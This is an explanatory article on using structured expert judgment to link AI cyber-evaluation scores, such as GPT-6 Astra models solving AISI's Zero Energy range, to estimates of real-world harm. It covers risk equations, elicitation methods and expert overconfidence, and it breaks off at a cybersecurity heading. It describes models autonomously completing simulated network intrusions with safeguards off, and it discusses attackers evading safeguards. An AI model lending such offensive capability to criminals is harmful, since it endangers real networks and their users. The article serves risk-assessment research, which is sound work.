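# Structured expert judgment for linking AI evaluation tasks to real-world harm

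## Why a test score does not measure harm by itself

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures for obtaining numerical estimates from specialists when measurements are missing or too few. Engineers have used it for reactor accidents, volcanologists for eruptions, and the World Health Organization for foodborne diseases. Researchers have recently also applied it to artificial intelligence, to estimate how much harm people could do with a model given how well the model did on a test.

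A recent case shows why such estimates are useful. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The US standards institute NIST defines cyber ranges as expert-built simulated networks with a chain of vulnerabilities, used to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Zero Energy is harder than this definition suggests because its builders planted no attack route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

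Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models began on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login details. They were told only to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator account for the fictional company's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

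Suppose an official has this result and must decide whether criminals have become more dangerous, and by how much. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has already given a general answer. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That may well be right, but risk depends on several factors, and a hacking exercise measures only some of them.

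### Capability and risk

Zero Energy is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do under set conditions. Like most such evaluations, it uses a proxy task, one whose result evaluators take as a sign of an ability that matters outside the test. The company in the test is fictional, so its administrator password is useless, but the result matters because an attacker who can get that password could perhaps take over a real network too. Even as a measure of ability, a score is approximate. AISI's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, cautioned against reading any single benchmark result as "a precise measure of AI capability".

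Risk is a different quantity, with different units. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define it as the product of three things: how often someone sets a harmful sequence of events in motion, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm if it does. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies AI risk management. For cyberattacks they split the first factor in two, which gives:

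expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 10 successful attacks a year, causing $20 million in damage. A model that doubles the chance of success raises the damage to $40 million. If it also makes attempts so cheap that each group makes 50 a year instead of 5, the damage rises to $400 million. Most of that increase comes from the number of attempts, which Zero Energy does not measure, although the cost of $168 per run gives some indication of it.

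The effect on the number of attempts is plausible. In September 2026, months after a model had first completed one of AISI's easier ranges, software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Their software searched faster and more thoroughly than a person, and it was cheap to run at scale. So the rise seems to come more from quick, cheap attacks on neglected systems than from original research of the kind that solved Zero Energy. Incident counts are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on what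 victims notice and report, and they arrive after the decision about releasing a model.

The official therefore has to add information about people, tools, defences and motives to turn the 12 successful runs into an estimate of damage.

The models worked alone in Zero Energy, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. A practised ransomware gang and an inexperienced teenager would presumably gain different amounts. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so an estimate about criminals has to include their chance of getting round those safeguards or finding another model that lacks them. The NCSC says attackers already pair hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

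The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A routing error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Detection could matter a good deal. In the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% success on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion.

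Motives are even harder to infer from a test. A criminal who wants money may have no reason to attack a well-defended research company when easier victims are available. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors.

These gaps bias the estimate in different directions. The lack of human defenders makes the models look more dangerous than they would be on a guarded network. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI wants readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve it. The network's small size makes the attack harder by offering fewer ways in, but easier by leaving less to navigate. The net effect can't be calculated from the 12 runs, so someone who knows how real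 intrusions go has to judge it.

Murray and colleagues observe that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set their thresholds on capability rather than harm. That is defensible when the data on harm are so thin, but whoever sets a threshold must have some idea of what would happen above it, and this judgment about harm is left unstated.

### The vocabulary of an estimate

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from having access to an AI system. If a gang has a 20% chance of getting malware onto a company's machines without a model and a 30% chance with one, the uplift is ten percentage points. This is also a 50% relative increase, so anyone reporting uplift has to specify which figure they are giving.

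The inference gap is the difference between what a test measures and the real-world ability that people infer from it. One example is the difference between recovering a password hash in an unmonitored simulation and holding a hospital to ransom while its security staff fight back. The term comes from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which argues that more hacking puzzles of the same sort would not narrow the gap. Murray and colleagues prefer tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model.

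Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for asking specialists for numerical judgments and how uncertain they are about them. For example, an analyst might ask eight people who investigate break-ins for a living to estimate the gang's chance of success in each condition, working separately and giving their reasons.

Experts usually answer in quantiles. A quantile is the value below which an expert puts a given share of the probability. Suppose an investigator estimates how many British manufacturers will suffer a successful ransomware attack next year, and gives 40 as the 5% quantile, 90 as the 50% quantile and 300 as the 95% quantile. The investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that the number will be below 40, a 50% chance that it will be below 90, and a 5% chance that it will be above 300. The range from 40 to 300 is then a 90% probability interval, meaning that the investigator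 thinks it has a 90% chance of containing the true number. The interval extends much further above 90 than below it. A single best guess of 90 would leave out the possibility of a very bad year, which could determine the decision.

An expert is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an expert gives 90% intervals for a hundred quantities, about 90 of the true values should fall inside those intervals. If only 50 do, the intervals are too narrow and the expert is overconfident. One answer cannot show whether an expert is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals should miss one time in ten.

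### What makes a judgment structured

Experts already infer real-world harm from test results, but they usually express these judgments in words rather than numbers. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could be a "meaningful risk" to systems in actual use if attackers used it, citing the model's consistent success at finding and exploiting serious vulnerabilities. The company added that these abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The judgment may be sound, but a reader cannot tell whether "meaningful" means one extra break-in per hundred attempts or twice as many break-ins. NCSC similarly calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. Replacing "highly likely" with an exact probability would still leave the size of the increase unspecified.

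Murray and colleagues object to such wording because it is hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts that damage will grow tenfold and the yearly figures show no change, its makers know something needs correcting. A prediction that damage will grow "significantly" is much harder to check against those figures.

A structured judgment starts with a question precise enough to have an answer. "Will criminals become more dangerous?" is too vague. A usable version might be, "Suppose established ransomware groups with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra make 100 attempts to gain control of an administrator account at British companies that have more than 1,000 employees and a round-the-clock security team. How many attempts would succeed within 30 days?" If experts have to guess at these details, each will answer a slightly different question. In SaferAI's first pilot with cyber specialists,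 participants wanted to know what defences to assume, how well the criminals could use a language model and how long they had.

The experts then write down their reasons along with their numbers. Two experts may both answer 30, one because the model seems very capable and the other because company defences seem very poor. Better defences ought to change the second answer more than the first. The experts also state their uncertainty, normally as quantiles. The organisers combine the answers using a rule they fixed beforehand, such as a plain average, so that nobody can choose a rule to get the result they want.

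In some methods, the analyst also asks seed questions, whose true answers he or she knows or will soon know but the experts do not. A seed question for the ransomware panel could ask how many incidents a national agency recorded in a quarter for which it has yet to publish figures. The analyst uses the answers to judge how far to trust each expert on the target question, whose true answer nobody knows. Without seed questions, that judgment has to rest on each expert's reputation or how confident they sound.

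Structured expert judgment does not supply knowledge that the experts lack. A panel with no relevant experience can follow every step and still produce well-documented guesses, and a figure such as 23% can look more reliable than the opinions behind it. The method does let outsiders see which assumption produced the number and argue with it.

### From RAND to AI

The Delphi method, the oldest of the well-known procedures, was developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven specialists to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The specialists answered a series of questionnaires rather than debating face to face. Between rounds they received information drawn from one another's answers and could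 revise their own. Dalkey and Helmer published the experiment in 1963.

Nuclear safety engineers faced a problem that looks more like the present one. In the 1970s there had been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate their frequency by counting, so engineers had to estimate the probability of a disaster from the failures that would lead to it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the physicist Norman Rasmussen directed for the US government, used expert estimates for this and documented each step of the elicitation so that other scientists could review it. The documentation showed how widely the experts differed, which raised the questions of which experts to believe and how to combine their answers into one.

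Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, treated an expert's probability statements as a hypothesis that data can test in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. In his classical model, experts answer seed questions from their own field, and their scores determine each expert's weight in the combined estimate. Scientists at the volcano observatory on Montserrat have used the model for many years, and nuclear safety researchers have also used it.

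The method reached AI late. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked forecasters about the abilities of future models and their effect on society. Murray and colleagues note that the study measured this effect only indirectly, by the chance that AI would rank among the public's main worries in an opinion poll. SaferAI went further in a March 2025 pilot, asking cyber specialists to turn results on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, into probabilities that a criminal group would succeed. SaferAI's general method for whole scenarios followed in December. The pilot's team regards heavy reliance on experts as a stage that better measurement should shorten, but sees little alternative for now because many of the risks have no past cases to count.

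### Two ways to be wrong

An estimate that starts from a test result can fail for two separate reasons. The experts may be inaccurate, either because their intervals are too narrow or because they misjudge how often attacks succeed. Or the test may be a poor measure of the ability that matters, in which case a change in the score should hardly have changed the estimate.

The quality of the proxy and the accuracy of the experts are separate problems. Investigators with an excellent record on seed questions about past ransomware attacks have shown that they know ransomware, but not that they know what a win on Zero Energy implies for a guarded network, since no past attack could have taught them that. Even with a far more realistic exercise, someone would still have to estimate how many gangs will use the model and how often, and that person may be badly overconfident. Murray and colleagues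 suspect that the proxy is the larger problem. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may lie in which measurements are informative about real-world use, and further measurements of the same kind would not reduce it.

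## Turning a harm scenario into questions experts can answer

Before experts give any numbers, an analyst has to decide which attack to consider, which quantities to ask about and what the experts should assume. These choices can change the final estimate as much as the experts' answers do. In SaferAI's method, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, the analyst makes these choices in six steps. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

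### Choosing a scenario and breaking it down

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states. SaferAI's lists of each give 560 combinations, too many to study in detail. The team dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that had happened often and that AI seemed likely to help with. The nine that remained include phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small companies and sabotage of large infrastructure. Murray and colleagues accept this bias towards familiar attacks because they look only 12 months ahead, but their estimates could leave out an attack that only AI makes possible.

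In the second step, the analyst builds a risk model, a chain of quantities that leads from the attacker to the damage. The equation resembles the one for expected damage given earlier, but splits the chance of success into the steps of the attack:

harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × product of step probabilities × damage per success

Take an invented example. Fifty criminal groups each attack four companies a year. To succeed, a group has to get into the network, gain administrator control and encrypt the company's files. The chances of these steps are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40, and each successful attack costs the victim $5 million:

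50 × 4 × (0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40) × $5 million = $30 million a year

So six of the 200 attempts (3%) succeed. Each probability applies only to attacks that have reached that step. For example, the 0.25 means that a quarter of the groups that get in go on to gain administrator control.

SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Some steps can be done in more than one way. A group might get in through a phishing email, with a chance of 0.20, or through a flaw in the company's website, with a chance of 0.125. If the group can try both and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.20 + 0.125 − (0.20 × 0.125) = 0.30. If trying one rules out the other, the group's chance is at most 0.20.

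The definitions of the quantities matter too. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, used a shorter breakdown for worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) that destroy or encrypt data. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiplied the chance that the class could launch such a worm, the chance that at least one member would be willing to, and the damage. They later thought they should have made the number of attackers a separate quantity. An expert who estimates willingness also has to guess the size of the class, because a class of tens of thousands of hackers is far more likely to contain one willing member than a class of about five states.

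### Estimating the baseline

The third step is to estimate every quantity for a world without AI, so that the analyst can later work out how much AI adds. SaferAI used police and government figures, security companies' reports, news coverage and past cases, and had a specialist review each risk model. Murray and colleagues also tested whether such a review catches mistakes. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test used only one reviewer, and a reviewer can't correct an estimate when the true figure is unknown.

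Published estimates of the cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, and security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* assessed 27 of these estimates and produced its own of about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. GovAI scaled up a British government survey of businesses and an American academic survey of individuals to cover the world, so the result depends on how well victims in two rich countries represent everyone else.

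Spending on defence also differs from the damage in SaferAI's equation, because companies pay for it whether or not anyone attacks them. An analyst checking a risk model against the $500 billion total should exclude this spending.

A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year on GovAI's central estimate, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies say they would consider further safeguards. But GovAI thinks the data are too incomplete to detect such a rise directly, so estimates of AI's effect are both important and hard to check afterwards.

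A bad baseline distorts relative estimates less than absolute ones. Suppose each successful attack in the invented example actually costs $15 million instead of $5 million. Annual harm is then three times as large with or without AI, but the percentage increase from AI is the same. A company that set its threshold in dollars would still underestimate the harm by a factor of three.

For rare disasters, the problem is a lack of cases. Halstead and Righetti count only two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion: WannaCry, at roughly $1 billion, and NotPetya, at roughly $10 billion, both in 2017. That implies about a 13% chance of such an attack each year and an expected cost on the order of $1 billion a year, but one more attack would raise the estimated frequency by half. Older cases are little help. One dataset lists $67 billion in damage from the 2004 worm MyDoom without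 giving a method, and Halstead and Righetti consider that figure a substantial overestimate.

Baselines also go out of date. Most of SaferAI's statistics came from a period before criminals widely used AI. British officials now see AI-assisted attacks rising, so recent incident counts can no longer serve as a no-AI baseline. Analysts have to rely on older figures, which predate changes in defences.

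### From a test result to a probability

In the fourth step, for each quantity, the analyst chooses an indicator, which is a measurement of the AI model that experts can base their estimate on. Uplift studies are expensive, and each applies only to the AI model it tested, so Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks. They looked for benchmarks that current AI models had not mastered and other researchers trusted, with realistic tasks that could be ranked by difficulty.

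They kept two of more than 20 candidate benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests how well an AI model can deceive people, but the companion study by Murray and colleagues had to use them even for steps that depend on deception, so the experts had very little evidence for those steps. Benchmarks can also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. Once every new AI model solves nearly all the tasks, the score cannot distinguish between them.

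The fifth step is to link the indicator to the quantity. For the middle step of the invented attack, the analyst might ask:

"If this is the hardest task the model can solve, and a criminal group with full access to the model is already inside the network, what is the chance that the group gains administrator control?"

The experts answer this question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Suppose they say 0.35 for a fairly hard task and 0.65 for the hardest one, compared with 0.25 without AI. If nothing else changes, the estimated annual harm rises from $30 million to $42 million with the first answer and to $78 million with the second. By interpolating between the answers, the analyst can then use a new AI model's test score to estimate harm without convening another panel.

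This takes a lot of work. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten quantities, with five tasks for each quantity, so every expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range and reasons for each one. Under the IDEA protocol, they did this twice. To reduce the burden, the team did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Even so, it used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios and language models playing cybersecurity specialists for the other eight.

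### How the wording changes the answer

Saying that an AI model "can solve" a task could mean that it solved the task once in a hundred tries or that it almost never fails. An attacker who can easily retry may need only one success, but an attacker who sets off an alarm with each failure needs reliability. Murray and colleagues tell experts to assume that the model solves the named task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails on anything harder. Real AI models are less consistent, and may solve a hard task but fail an easier one of a different kind.

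The test also has to match the question the experts answer. In SaferAI's companion study, the benchmark result stands for the hardest task that an AI model can complete in a single attempt. But a model that solves a task only half the time may still pass, and the analyst will then apply an estimate that the experts made for a much more reliable model. Repeating the test would fix this.

Halstead and Righetti asked experts to imagine an uplift study in which access to AI let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop "elite exploits" within three months of full-time work. An elite exploit is code that can take over more than 10 million computers without their users doing anything. The question specifies the attacker, the time and the success rate, and its outcome is much closer to real harm than solving a puzzle is. But it is harder to apply to an actual AI model. Halstead and Righetti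 could not rule out that an unrestricted version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos would meet the condition, but the evidence came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, not from moderately skilled hackers.

The period a question covers also affects the answer. In their first survey, Halstead and Righetti asked about attackers' capability and willingness over three months. In the second, they asked about 12 months because they wanted an annual risk. If the chance of an attack is 10% in each quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.90⁴, or about 34%. Reporting the three-month figure as the annual risk would understate it by more than two-thirds.

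Experts also need to know whether the AI model's safeguards are on. Halstead and Righetti's default scenario was an AI model that anyone could download, with no safeguards, and they asked separately about more restricted releases. SaferAI likewise assumed that attackers had complete access to the dangerous abilities. Estimates made this way show how much harm an ability could do, but overstate the risk from a product whose safeguards work.

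Defences are harder to specify, because defenders can use the same AI model. The question writer might ask experts to assume that defences stay as they are today, or that companies first use AI to find and repair their own flaws. Halstead and Righetti assume no benefit to defenders in their equation for the added risk. To estimate the net effect of a release, experts would also have to estimate that benefit, which probably changes over time. An AI model may find a flaw and write a repair within hours, but customers can take weeks to install it.

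### Combining the answers

The sixth step combines the estimates. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and SaferAI's software fits a probability distribution to each estimate. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's distributions and calculates the harm. The software repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, and the results show how likely the harm is to exceed any given amount.

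Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps related opinions together. An expert who thinks attackers are very skilled will probably assign high probabilities to several steps. If the software mixed one expert's high answer with another's low one, the extremes would tend to cancel out and the result would look too certain.

The ranges can also change the average. For quantities such as the number of attempts, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is:

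(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If each group in the invented example most likely makes 4 attempts a year, but could make anywhere from 1 to 19, the mean is 6. The expected harm is then $45 million, rather than the $30 million an analyst would get by multiplying the best guesses.

The simulation covers uncertainty about averages, but not how much the harm varies around them. An average of six successful attacks a year might mean two in one year and eleven in the next, and one of them could do a hundred times the usual damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling such events separately.

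A more basic problem is that steps may depend on one another. Suppose half of the companies in the example have weak security and half have strong security:

| Step | Weak security | Strong security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gain administrator control | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Encrypt files | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 3%, as before. But nearly 16% of attacks on the weak companies succeed and almost none on the strong ones do, so the true overall rate is 7.9%. The annual harm is $79 million, not $30 million. The error from using averages is as large as the effect of the most capable AI model in the example.

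Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Most groups that get in have attacked a weak company, so their chance of gaining administrator control is about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for an average company, and their chance of then encrypting the files is about 0.69. SaferAI therefore tells experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. However, an expert who does this but still pictures an average company will say 0.25.

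When attackers have alternative routes, dependence usually has the opposite effect. A company that trains its staff to spot phishing probably also fixes security flaws in its website promptly, so the two routes tend to fail together. The chance that at least one works is then lower than the formula for independent routes gives.

The number of attacks can also depend on their success. If a success rate high enough to raise the harm to $78 million also attracts another 50 groups, the harm becomes $156 million. Murray and colleagues leave this link out because each added link requires more estimates. Large losses could also lead companies to improve their defences. Halstead and Righetti avoid part of this problem by estimating the damage from only the first major worm of the year, since that worm might prompt either better security or imitators.

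### Asking for the total directly

Because a breakdown can go wrong in many ways, an analyst might prefer to ask experts for the annual harm directly. Research on forecasting gives some support to each approach. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a question down sometimes makes estimates more accurate, because people can analyse the parts more easily than the whole. They also cite work in economics and forecasting in which simple models generally match or beat complicated ones, especially when data are sparse. Data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse, which favours a short breakdown over a long one.

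People's direct forecasts of an event can contradict their own estimates of the factors that determine it. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants first estimated the chance that an adversary would act. They then estimated how likely the adversary thought she was to succeed, and the lowest chance of success at which she would act. Participants who think the adversary's confidence probably exceeds that minimum should put the chance that she acts above 50%, but the direct forecasts often did not fit the later answers. The choice of method can therefore change the result even with the same people, though the inconsistency does not show which answer was more accurate.

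A direct estimate can draw on knowledge that is hard to break into steps. For example, an expert may know how often state hackers get into government networks without knowing how they do it. A detailed breakdown makes the expert consider particular routes, and SaferAI's equations assign zero probability to any unlisted route. But a breakdown also shows whether experts disagree about the attackers, the defences or the damage, and therefore what further research might settle.

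GovAI used both approaches for these reasons, and in the hope that a gap between the results would reveal disagreement with the structure of its risk model. A large gap appeared for one question. When Halstead and Righetti asked experts to estimate the total annual damage from data-damaging worms without further progress in AI, the median answer was about $15 billion, roughly ten times the historical rate. The two researchers found this implausible and gave more weight to their other estimates.

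Very small probabilities may explain part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such a disaster cost $5 trillion, that chance would add nearly $5 billion to the expected annual damage. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one, but choosing one over the other here changes the expected damage by billions of dollars.

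That does not show the breakdown is right, since Halstead and Righetti supplied its damage figures themselves and the historical rate is based on two attacks. Neither approach has been shown to be more accurate for AI risk, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. A short breakdown seems better as the main estimate because others can correct its parts, and a direct estimate is a quick way to check whether the breakdown has left out something important.

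### Measuring cost instead

Google DeepMind's approach starts from the resources an attack requires. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the resources needed for the most demanding parts of an attack. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which puts attacks that rely on one beyond most criminals.

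*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes a way to track the cost of carrying out cyberattacks much as statisticians track inflation, with a basket of typical attacks in place of a basket of goods. The research team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked out seven types of attack. The next stages are to find each attack's bottlenecks, test how far an AI model reduces the cost of overcoming them, and combine the savings into a score.

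To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security specialists at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including WannaCry and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase, the specialists estimated the working days and expenses that a typical Google security expert would need without AI. The team counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources. On average, preparing the malware or other tools took about 36% and gathering information about the target took about 19%.

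These shares limit how much any single ability can save. If an AI model halved the cost of preparing the tools, an attack with the average shares would become only 18% cheaper. If it made that phase free, the other 64% of the cost would remain. But a criminal group that lacked the skill to make the tools might be able to attack for the first time, which an average cost for Google's experts does not capture.

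To estimate the harm from cheaper attacks, someone still has to estimate how many more attacks there would be and how many would succeed. DeepMind's published results also don't measure cost directly. They give the share of 50 hacking challenges that an AI model solved, so readers have to infer how much money or time the model would save a real attacker.

Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because an analyst can define them for any kind of risk, whereas a cost has to combine time, money and knowledge in one unit. They regard the two approaches as complementary and consider costs when estimating the number of attempts. A computing bill like the one for Zero Energy covers only part of the cost of an attempt, since criminals also have to choose targets, avoid arrest and collect the money.

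## How overconfident experts are when they state their uncertainty

SaferAI's simulation draws its values from the ranges that experts give. If those ranges are too narrow, the estimate of harm looks more certain than it should, and the worst outcomes seem less likely than they are. Psychologists have tested such ranges since the 1960s and usually find them too narrow, sometimes far too narrow.

### Counting the misses

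Suppose an analyst asks a ransomware investigator 20 seed questions, and the investigator gives a 90% interval for each. About 18 of the true values should fall inside the intervals. If only 12 do, the hit rate is 60%, which is 30 percentage points too low.

Even a well-calibrated expert can have bad luck. If the questions are independent, each true value has a 10% chance of falling outside its interval, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of any number of misses:

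| True values inside the intervals | Chance that a well-calibrated expert gets this many or fewer |
|---|---|
| 17 | 32% |
| 16 | 13% |
| 15 | 4% |
| 14 | 1% |
| 12 | 0.04% |

An investigator with 16 hits may well be calibrated. But a calibrated investigator would get 12 or fewer only about once in 2,400 tests, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than luck for a score that low.

With fewer questions, luck is harder to rule out, so a short test can expose a very overconfident expert but can't do much to confirm that an expert is well calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2018) calculate in *Expert Elicitation* that a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more true values out of ten, and a 1% chance of missing four or more. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* uses a stricter test, which treats experts as badly calibrated until the data show otherwise. In one group that answered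 16 questions, even the best expert, with 14 hits, failed this test.

The calculation is also valid only if the misses have separate causes. If ten of the questions concern the same year, and attacks surged that year, the investigator might miss all ten for that one reason. The direction of the misses matters too. If all eight missed values lie above the intervals, the investigator is underestimating ransomware, and wider intervals would only partly fix that.

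### Students and political experts

In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa at Harvard asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 43% did. Asking for more extreme bounds hardly helped. Ranges given with 99.8% confidence still missed 40% of the answers, and ranges between "astonishingly" low and high values missed 38%. The students seem to have barely distinguished being very sure from being almost certain.

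Experts' 90% intervals typically contain the truth only about 50% of the time, according to Haran's dissertation on overconfidence, which cites experiments that Joshua Klayman and colleagues published in 1999. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval that contains the truth half the time must be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The investigator forecasting successful ransomware attacks on British manufacturers gave a range of 40 to 300, with a median of 90. If this investigator is as overconfident as a typical laboratory participant, the interval should run from about 12 to about 1,700, widened on a logarithmic scale because the number of attacks can't be negative.

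The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much longer test, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave more than 80,000 probabilities for future events. These experts were also overconfident, although they gave probabilities rather than intervals. Outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the outcomes they called certain did not happen. They predicted about as well outside their speciality as within it, and the experts whom the media consulted most were worse calibrated than their less famous colleagues.

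### Specialists answering questions from their own field

Studies of students answering trivia might be a poor guide to how overconfident engineers are about engineering. Colson and Cooke note that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, and that experts' scores on these questions don't predict how they perform in their own field. Seed questions about the experts' own work provide better evidence.

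Colson and Cooke collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015 that used seed questions. Most studies had ten. According to Cooke's *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), the subjects included volcanoes, melting ice sheets, mistakes by air traffic controllers and the effectiveness of surgery. Each expert received a calibration score, which is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly.

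Only 87 of the 320 experts (27%) scored above 0.05, a common cut-off in statistics. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the studies, nobody scored above 0.05.

Some of the other 233 may have had a problem other than narrow intervals, because the score also falls if the true values lie mostly above an expert's medians, even when the intervals contain them. But the test is not very demanding. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, and someone who misses three values out of ten can still pass.

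Experts on the same panel can also differ enormously. Nine specialists in Great Lakes ecology answered 13 seed questions on topics such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. Their scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, although all nine had strong credentials.

Hit rates show more directly how narrow the intervals are. In 2017 the Australian Department of Defence asked specialists how many aircraft of a proposed new type it would lose in service. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues found in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* that the average expert's 90% intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time on the seed questions.

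Experts were overconfident in their forecasts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts in April 2020, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians. The median expert predicted 30,000 British deaths by the end of the year, but the official count was about 75,000. Only 36% of the experts' 75% intervals contained that figure. On three other questions, about infections and the share of infected people who would die, 40%, 42% and 57% of the intervals contained the answer. The four questions were not independent tests, because their answers partly depended on one another and the researchers had to estimate the true number of infections.

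However, the experts did much better than the public. Recchia and colleagues put the same questions to 2,086 laypeople, whose intervals contained the true value only 8% to 20% of the time. Laypeople who did well on a numeracy test still did far worse than the experts. An expert can therefore be badly overconfident and still be much more useful than someone with no relevant knowledge.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, found less overconfidence using a question format designed to reduce it. They asked groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts about infection rates, and 34 ecologists and biologists about populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time. These questions differed in both difficulty and format from those the aircraft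 engineers answered, so the results don't show that ecologists are better calibrated than aircraft engineers.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

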